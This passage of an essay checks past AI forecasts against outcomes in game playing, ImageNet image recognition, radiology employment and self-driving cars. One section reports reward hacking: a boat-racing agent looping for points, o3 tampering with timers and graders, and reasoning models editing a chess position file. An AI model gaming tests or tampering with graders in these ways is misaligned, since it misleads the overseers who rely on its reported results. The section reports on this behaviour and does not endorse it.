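Levermore (2023) reviewed the same survey three years later and marked the Atari item as unmet. He counted a milestone only if a lab had publicly achieved it, and no lab had shown a program beating testers at every Atari game. The word "all" in the survey item supports his reading, though "feasible" supports Grace's. Levermore's scoring method treats the experts' forecast as a 10% chance that the milestone would be met, which scores 0.01 if it is unmet and 0.81 if it is met (lower is better). He concluded that game playing had advanced more slowly than the experts expected, but Grace's reading of this item gives the opposite answer.

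Grace's reading is stronger, since the survey defined "feasible" explicitly. But neither reading shows much about how well Agent57 learned. It needed tens of billions of frames for the hardest games, which is decades of continuous play, while the tester had two hours of practice. The survey had a separate item about winning at Atari after 20 minutes of training, and Levermore marked that as unmet too. A milestone that limited practice would have been a better sign of humanlike learning than one that covered more games.

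### StarCraft and Dota 2

StarCraft and Dota 2 were the obvious next targets because players can't see the whole map, must act in real time, and may wait many minutes to find out whether a plan worked. Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so that December, less than two weeks before the deadline. Like the first AlphaGo, it learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. By late 2019, a version with stricter limits on its speed and view ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Levermore still marked StarCraft as unmet in 2023. The survey had asked for a program that could beat the best players at least half the time using video of the screen, while AlphaStar received data about units directly from the game.

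OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, after training on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

OpenAI trained its Dota program with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm it had published in 2017, and used the same algorithm in 2022 to make its chatbots follow instructions.

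### General-purpose models and unfamiliar games

Researchers had to train an Atari program from scratch for each new game. By 2026 they were testing general-purpose models on games the models had never seen and comparing them with people who were also new to the games.

In early 2026, models scored far below people on two new sets of games. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and gave people two minutes on each. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, even though it could pause the game to think. In March, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve all of these games, but the best models scored below 1%.

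The ARC-AGI-3 figure was out of date within six months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24, and GPT-6 at 99.95% on September 2. The organizers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

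Part of the jump came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A different harness preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with such a harness and 62.7% with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that the best standard result was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. As with Ape-X, the headline score depends on both the quality of the system and the conditions of the test, but even the standard scores are far higher than those from March.

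It is less certain how far the skill extends beyond this style of puzzle. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. The private test's creator thought the results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the model's reasoning might still have improved more broadly.

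*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) used 70 text-only games with hidden rules, of which Opus 5 won 50. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, which is a lower bar than one person winning all 70. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 18 games unaided and 69 when the researchers told it the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them. The tests ended in August, before GPT-6 came out.

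AI results on longer commercial games are mixed. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, far worse than a top player with 50 hours of practice.

AI is probably still weakest at fast games that depend on vision. On GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games, a novice human made 64.1% of the possible progress and an expert 82.6%. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that every tested model scored below the novice. In *Game2Player* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 518 other web games, which raised its progress on GameWorld from 30.0% to 53.1%. Practice on many games thus carried over to new ones, an effect that no Atari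 score from 2015 to 2017 had measured.

### The boat that never finished the race

In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

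This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Much more capable systems also do it. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done it in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. Asked to make a program faster, o3 sometimes tampered with the timer, or found and returned the answer that the grading software had already computed. Earlier that year Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told reasoning models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that stored the position.

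Unlike o3, the boat program had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the points. When METR asked o3 whether its behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so understanding the intended goal was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

By 2026 some people who built game tests were guarding against cheating in advance. Battleday and colleagues restricted each AI agent to a single session so that it couldn't cheat by opening another. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra tools for writing code and reported seeing no attempt to break out of the test environment.

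One remedy OpenAI suggested in 2016 was to let people's judgments guide training. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for this. People compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behavior, a second network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the program trained on those predictions. The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. By 2022, it was a standard step in training chatbots.

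### What the Atari trend was worth

The timetable was good for a one-year forecast, provided the amount of computing could vary. If Grace is right about Agent57, experts expected Atari as a whole to take longer than it did. Brundage expected too much progress on the hardest Atari game.

More carried over from game-playing research to later AI than the games themselves would suggest. Developers used both training on human preferences and the algorithm behind the Dota program to build chatbots, and performance kept rising with computing power. However, the game-playing programs did not grow into general-purpose models.

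The rising median Atari score had little warning value. Like Go, Atari games suited computers unusually well, so scores would probably have climbed even if advanced AI had been far off. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems generous, and it would raise a probability of 25% to 29%. Brundage showed that people could predict the median a year ahead, but that doesn't make it a good indicator. The boat was more useful because it was a correct sign that systems trained to raise a score would exploit mistakes in how people had defined it, though it was almost no help in predicting when advanced AI would arrive.

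## Image recognition and the ImageNet contest

Atari scores interested mostly researchers, but the period's other famous trend, how often a program could name what was in a photograph, was easy for anyone to grasp. By 2015 the best programs had a lower error rate than the published figure for people. That result led to two much bigger claims, that machines could now see as people do and that jobs built on looking at images would soon disappear.

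### The contest and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. Its makers ran a yearly contest using part of the collection from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog. The program then had to label 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organizers kept secret.

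Each photograph had only one official label, which was a problem because a picture labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph:

top-5 error = (photographs where all five guesses are wrong) / (all photographs)

The winning errors in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, fell by more than 90% in seven years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
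|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without deep neural networks | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which led much of the field to adopt neural networks. The organizers retired the image recognition part of the contest after 2017 because little error was left to remove.

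### Where the human figure came from

The 5.1% error rate given for people came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues found that untrained people did badly because they forgot, or never knew, that a category such as a particular breed of terrier was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two labelers who practiced first. One practiced on 500 photographs, labeled 1,500 from the test and got 5.1% wrong. The other practiced on 100, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. They worked at about one photograph a minute, with a list of all 1,000 categories and 13 example pictures of each.

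Karpathy built the labeling tool and later argued against reading too much into AlphaGo. He says people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", and he recalls having to learn a lot about dog breeds.

The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on a sample of 1,500 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), from Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94%, and *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% the same month. Both results were described as better than people, but the differences from 5.1% are too small to tell. ResNet's 3.57%, in December, was clearly lower, but the researchers got it by combining the answers of several networks. According to *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), a single large ResNet given one view of each photograph had an error of about 6.7%.

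The labeler and the machine also failed on different photographs. About two-thirds of the labeler's mistakes came from not knowing the categories well enough, most often from confusing similar breeds or species. GoogLeNet was much better at telling these apart, but it struggled with small or thin objects, photographs with color filters, and drawings or toys. The labeler never missed an object because it was small or thin. The machines therefore overtook a person on a test that rewarded knowing 120 kinds of dog, and "human-level vision" is an odd description of that ability, though the ability is real.

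*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also warned that the result did not show machines were better than people at recognizing objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. Its network failed on 49% of the images of letter openers.

### What ResNet did show

ResNet was more important for its engineering than for outperforming people. Researchers wanted to build networks with more layers because each layer can build on the patterns that earlier layers found, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the networks worse. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a 30-layer network had a higher error than a 14-layer one.

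Ten months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks with 152 layers. They added shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers and add it back at the end:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. A block with nothing useful to add only has to learn to set F(x) to zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers. As a result, adding more layers stopped making networks perform worse.

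The deeper networks also improved results by a relative 28% on a separate test of finding objects in cluttered scenes. In 2015, that improvement was a better sign of general progress than the comparison with human performance, because it showed that the gain extended beyond the contest. The networks' shortcut connections are also part of the transformers behind today's language models.

### Could machines see as people do?

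Evidence against this existed before any program passed 5.1%. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Such altered photographs are called *adversarial examples*. The same change often made a second network mislabel the photograph too, even though that network was trained on different photographs, so the problem was not specific to one network.

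Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because so much of their computation is simple multiplying and adding. A typical input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or about 150,000 numbers. An attacker can shift every number by an invisible amount in whichever direction favors the wrong answer, and together these shifts add up to a large change in the output. Researchers have attempted defenses for more than a decade since, but the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still fairly describes this type of network.

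Adversarial examples need an attacker, but Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the 2015 result held up on new, ordinary photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, photographs from about the same years and the same instructions to workers. Every network did worse on the new set. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess, and from 96% to 90% with five. A top-5 error of 10% is about twice the famous human figure.

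The obvious suspicion was that years of competition had tuned the networks to the old test. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking barely changed. The results almost fit a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored 80% on the old photographs would be expected to score about 69% on the new ones, and each additional point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one additional point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, and they could almost exactly restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest new photographs. The progress was therefore real, although the scores were sensitive to small differences in the difficulty of the photographs. Other benchmarks can likewise show a trustworthy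 trend even when their scores don't support a reliable comparison with people.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people over a year, accepted more than one correct label per photograph, and found that the people, unlike the networks, were equally accurate on both sets. Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals, people were still ahead by 4 points on the old photographs and 10 on the new ones. On this fairer comparison, networks matched people about five years after the headlines, and only on part of the test.

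The official labels also made machines look worse than they were. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a later review in which nearly half of the apparent mistakes by strong networks were acceptable labels. But people could easily spot about 40% of the errors.

### Vision in 2026

Today's general-purpose models accept images as well as text, so they can attempt much more than name objects. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in September on 34 visual abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually performed best.

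| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscope and pathology images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues favored difficult tests that still had room for improvement, so a score of 77.0 for recognition doesn't mean the model misnames a quarter of ordinary objects. Still, the model is strongest on pictures that contain text or mathematics, and weaker at things a child can do. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from a system that had learned to see before it learned to reason.

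Other tests from 2026 measure that weakness directly. In January the best model scored 49.7% on *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 questions about basic visual skills, while adults scored 94.1%. In July *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. GPT-6 has come out since then, and given the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores over the same summer, the gap may now be smaller.

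GPT-6 Astra did take *HumanSightBench*, a test from November (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Su and colleagues wrote 2,876 questions and kept each one only if three people independently got it right. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. These figures exaggerate the gap between people and models, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already found easy. That is probably why the counting score is so far below the 82.7 in the table. The test still shows that there are hundreds of questions that any ordinary adult can answer by looking and the best models can't.

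*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on puzzles that people solve intuitively, which helps distinguish errors in seeing from errors in reasoning. In 66% of the failures on still images, the model had misread something visible, such as which way an object was facing. Different models also tended to fail a given puzzle for the same reason, which suggests that they share a limitation.

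Machines therefore did not see as people do in 2015, and they still do not quite do so today. General-purpose models arrived anyway. Anyone who thought humanlike vision had to come first, and so took adversarial examples as proof that advanced AI was far off, would have been wrong about the timing.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who built AlexNet, made the best-known forecast about jobs. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted in Inside Story. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

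Both deadlines have now passed. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers. He also points out that the remark combined a prediction about software with a recommendation about training doctors. The recommendation needs more support, since it follows from the prediction only if reading scans is most of the job, hospitals are free to let software do it, and demand for scans doesn't grow.

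None of those conditions held in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The number of radiologists grew faster at the Minnesota site of the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system. It has risen 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

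Radiologists use AI mostly for parts of their work. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that a tool one Mayo radiologist helped develop saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Another product drafts the conclusions of reports and saves close to an hour per shift. Some tools that US regulators have approved make scans cheaper and faster to produce, and Quiroz-Gutierrez names them as one reason doctors now order more scans, so AI has also given radiologists more to do. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

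Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labor markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one task in a job like this, people spend more time on the others. In addition, the main US public insurance programs pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if software missed a tumor.

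In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder reports that he also said he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

The best defense of his original remark starts with the payment rules. If the law requires a doctor to read every scan, radiologists will keep their jobs however good the software gets, so their numbers are weak evidence of whether he was right about the software. Training a radiologist also takes many years, so a student choosing a specialty in 2016 had to think about the 2030s and beyond, and advice can be sensible even if the danger comes late. And the software has become very good at some of the work. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, compared with 81.5 for the best earlier model and 45.5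 for people. As with ImageNet, though, the human score depends heavily on who took the test.

This defense is weaker than it seems. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.5 at marking the exact location of something in a flat medical image, such as an X-ray, while a specialized program scored 81.8, so even image analysis is not a single ability that software either has or lacks. Hinton was also certain of his five-year forecast and told people to act on it immediately. A doctor who was a college student in 2016 wrote in The New Republic about knowing a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The country now has a shortage of radiologists.

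Success on a benchmark was a poor guide to employment, and employment was an equally poor sign of how far AI had advanced. Radiologists had still not lost their jobs by December 2026, so a person waiting for that to happen before taking AI seriously would not yet have done so.

### What researchers reused

Most researchers who used ImageNet in 2017 wanted a trained network they could adapt to other tasks. To find pedestrians in street scenes, for example, they would start with a network already trained on ImageNet and train it further on a much smaller set of street pictures. The first stage is called *pretraining* and the second *fine-tuning*. This works because a network that can tell 1,000 categories apart has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for nearly any visual task.

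Computers had become much faster since 2012, but researchers were still pretraining on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried 300 million. Google had labeled these automatically, using signals from the web, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labeled "tortoise". Training took two months on 50 graphics chips. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on other tasks and compared it with one pretrained on ImageNet.

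| Task (each has its own scale; higher is better) | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on 300 million images | Pretrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Outlining objects | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating body joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

To see how the gain depended on the amount of data, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10, 30 and 100 million images. On finding and outlining objects, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

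score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

In this formula, a and b are constants for a given task, and each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, b, so going from 10 million to 100 million images helps about as much as going from 100 million to a billion.

Two findings look especially important now. The first is that bigger networks gained more from the extra data. When Sun and colleagues replaced ImageNet with the 300 million images, a 50-layer network improved by 1.87 points at finding objects and a 152-layer network improved by 3. An earlier study with 100 million images had found that the benefit leveled off, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small. The second finding is that the number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, labels from 18,000 categories worked hardly any better than labels from 1,000. Sun and colleagues saw their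 results as encouraging for methods that learn without human labels, which is how language models later did most of their learning.

Later work showed the same pattern. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that a separate group found the same logarithmic improvement in 2018 with photographs from Instagram. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used up to nearly 3 billion images and found that more data still produced better networks.

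A sceptic in 2017 could have read the same formula as a sign that progress would soon become impractical, since each fixed gain required ten times as much data. Sun and colleagues described the likely gains as modest. The formula also gave no reason to expect that one network would eventually write essays and prove theorems. It was evidence that combining pretraining, more data and larger networks improved results, and that nobody had yet found the limit.

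### How much of a warning was it?

Experts were right about the timing of progress in the contest, but Hinton was wrong about the timing in radiology. In September 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best programs. The first program passed the human score five months later. Matching people at vision in general has taken far longer, and after eleven years people are still well ahead on some simple tasks.

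More carried over to today's general-purpose models from image recognition than from Go or Atari. These models also begin with broad pretraining, improve with more data and larger networks, and use ResNet's shortcut connections. Most of this was already ordinary practice in image recognition by 2017.

Passing the human error rate of 5.1% was almost worthless as a warning sign. The best program's error had already fallen to 6.7% and was dropping every year, so some program was going to pass the human figure soon whether or not advanced AI was near. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise a 25% probability that advanced AI was near to about 27%. The reuse of pretrained networks deserved more attention, because it would have been less likely if every ability needed its own method. A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for that, which is at least as high as AlphaGo justified. However, the evidence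 was in tables of object-detection scores that few people outside the field read.

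## Self-driving cars

Driving was another job that computers with better vision seemed about to take over. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the excitement was excessive. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recalls that the press and public expected truck-driving jobs to disappear and roads to become safe almost at once. He responded with a list of dated predictions, most of them much later than the industry's, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day for 32 years.

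Driving seemed like a good test of general ability because a driver has to recognize objects, predict what other people will do and handle surprises, and no list of rules covers all of this. Unlike mastery of Go, self-driving cars came years later than their makers had promised, and many people took the delay as evidence about AI as a whole.

### What the industry promised

Companies used words like "self-driving" loosely. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, describes three levels of automation from an industry standard. A car with *conditional automation* drives itself in some conditions but may ask a person to take over. A car with *high automation* also drives itself only in some conditions, such as good weather, but doesn't need a person to take over. A car with *full automation* can drive wherever and whenever a person could. Today's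 driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, have high automation, and no car has full automation.

Six forecasts from the period had deadlines. Brooks cites the one from Daimler, and the other five come from talks, interviews and company announcements.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of Daimler, 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready | 2025 | True of robotaxis in a few cities, false of cars that drive anywhere |
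| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license at 16 | Late 2019 | False |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | False |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | False |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | False |
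| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | False |

Most of these forecasts missed by a wide margin. Five years after Zimmer's deadline, human drivers still carry most Lyft passengers. Ford never launched its robotaxi. Daimler's forecast, which had the longest deadline, was the only one to have some success, but Daimler had lost faith in it long before 2025. In November 2019 the company's new chief executive announced a "reality check", admitting that making the cars safe had proved harder than it had thought.

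The speakers were also selling something, or raising money to build it, and Urmson was describing a goal as much as making a forecast. He gave a better answer a year later, in March 2016, to an audience in Texas. He said newspapers suggested that the technology might be three years away or thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both, because it would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. This is roughly what happened. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

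Missed deadlines did not make everyone more careful. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted this, and jokingly agreed on Twitter to eat all the Tesla robotaxis on the road at the end of 2020.

### How Brooks's slower dates did

Brooks mostly named a year before which something would not happen.

| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
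|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Has not happened |
| A driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Correct, if the Phoenix suburbs don't count |
| Driverless taxi services across larger areas of 10 major cities | 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Too early to score |
| A driverless taxi service in a major city with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Probably wrong |
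| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Too early to score |

This is a much better record than the industry's, but "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right. The freeway lane forecast counts as correct even if nobody ever builds the lane. Someone who named a distant year for everything would seem right for a long time, so the predictions that named too late a year deserve more weight than the number of correct ones.

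Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Passengers choose where to go within the service area, as they would with Uber, so Brooks appears to have been about eight years too pessimistic. His best defense is that he required a driverless service to have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", and Waymo still has remote staff who help cars in difficulty. Waymo says these staff give the car information while the car does the driving. If that is accurate, the service meets his condition.

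In January 2020 Brooks wrote that none of his predictions had yet proved too pessimistic, and worried that he had been too optimistic. At the time, Waymo's service in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where it started, had 1,500 users a month and did not run in the rain. Brooks was right that the service was tiny, but it later grew into a large business, which would have been hard to foresee in 2020.

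### Why a good demonstration said so little

By 2015 a visitor could ride in one of Google's cars and watch it handle traffic well. The ride was almost no evidence that the car was ready for the public, because human drivers crash so rarely. Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed a thousand times as often would crash about once every 526 miles and would still complete a ten-mile demonstration safely 98% of the time.

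Even Musk's drive across the country would have shown little about safety. A car that crashed a hundred times as often as a human driver would have a 59% chance of completing the route of about 2,800 miles without a crash. Most tests also had a trained operator ready to take over.

The National Science and Technology Council explained the underlying difficulty in 2016. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and nobody can briefly describe how they drive. A skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident or get past a double-parked car. Each such situation is rare, but together they are common enough that a car has to handle nearly all of them correctly. A machine-learning system is most reliable in situations similar to those in its training data, and examples of rare events are hard to collect.

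Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and each comes up once per million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles. If every mistake caused a reported crash, the car could mishandle only about one in 526 of these encounters and still match human drivers. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves by 2015. After that distance, a developer would expect about 270 of the 1,000 kinds to remain unseen. Those remaining kinds also take the longest to find, so progress that looked fast at first slows down even if the developer does nothing wrong.

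### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it was at least as safe as people. They took the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes F, the chance of a death in any one mile, 0.0000000109. If a fleet is exactly that dangerous, then

chance of no deaths in n miles = (1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

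To have 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that an equally dangerous one would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need other kinds of evidence.

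Through June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the RAND figure of 275 million. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so most of them came after release. The RAND figure also applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo could hardly have prevented that death, but it still counts, because Waymo's comparisons and the national death rate both include crashes that were someone else's fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million.

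Waymo's data can show little about deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average American vehicle would have had about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, too few to distinguish reliably from one or two. Measuring a death rate like that to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over thirty times as many. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national rate is also a poor comparison, since it includes motorcycles and country roads, while Waymo's miles are mostly on city streets.

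Injuries are more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the RAND formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence on deaths is still weak.

### Where driverless cars stand in late 2026

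By Waymo's own count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The company adjusts the human injury figure upwards, on the grounds that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82% would fall to about 74%. But the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment, since crashes in which an airbag inflates are also down by 82% without one.

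The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes also show reductions in all three cities, but the largest is in San Francisco, at 90%. The studies cover different miles and seem to count different crashes, but a gap that wide is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

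Waymo's robotaxi business has grown quickly, but more slowly than once seemed likely. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 if the growth continued. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. If weekly rides had kept doubling roughly every five months, as they did until April 2025, they would have passed three million by then.

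Waymo's cars do not yet drive well everywhere. They began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 the company suspended freeway rides after some cars drove into construction zones, and it began restoring the service in late July. The recall after these incidents covered thousands of cars, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

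The fix did not last, and on November 5 three Waymos entered another closed section of freeway, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls later that month, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

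The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because those figures cover only ordinary streets. Waymo also says the freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries. A car can therefore have an excellent crash record and still mishandle a situation that has not yet hurt anyone. Road closures and police hand signals are the sort of rare case that the White House officials worried about ten years earlier.

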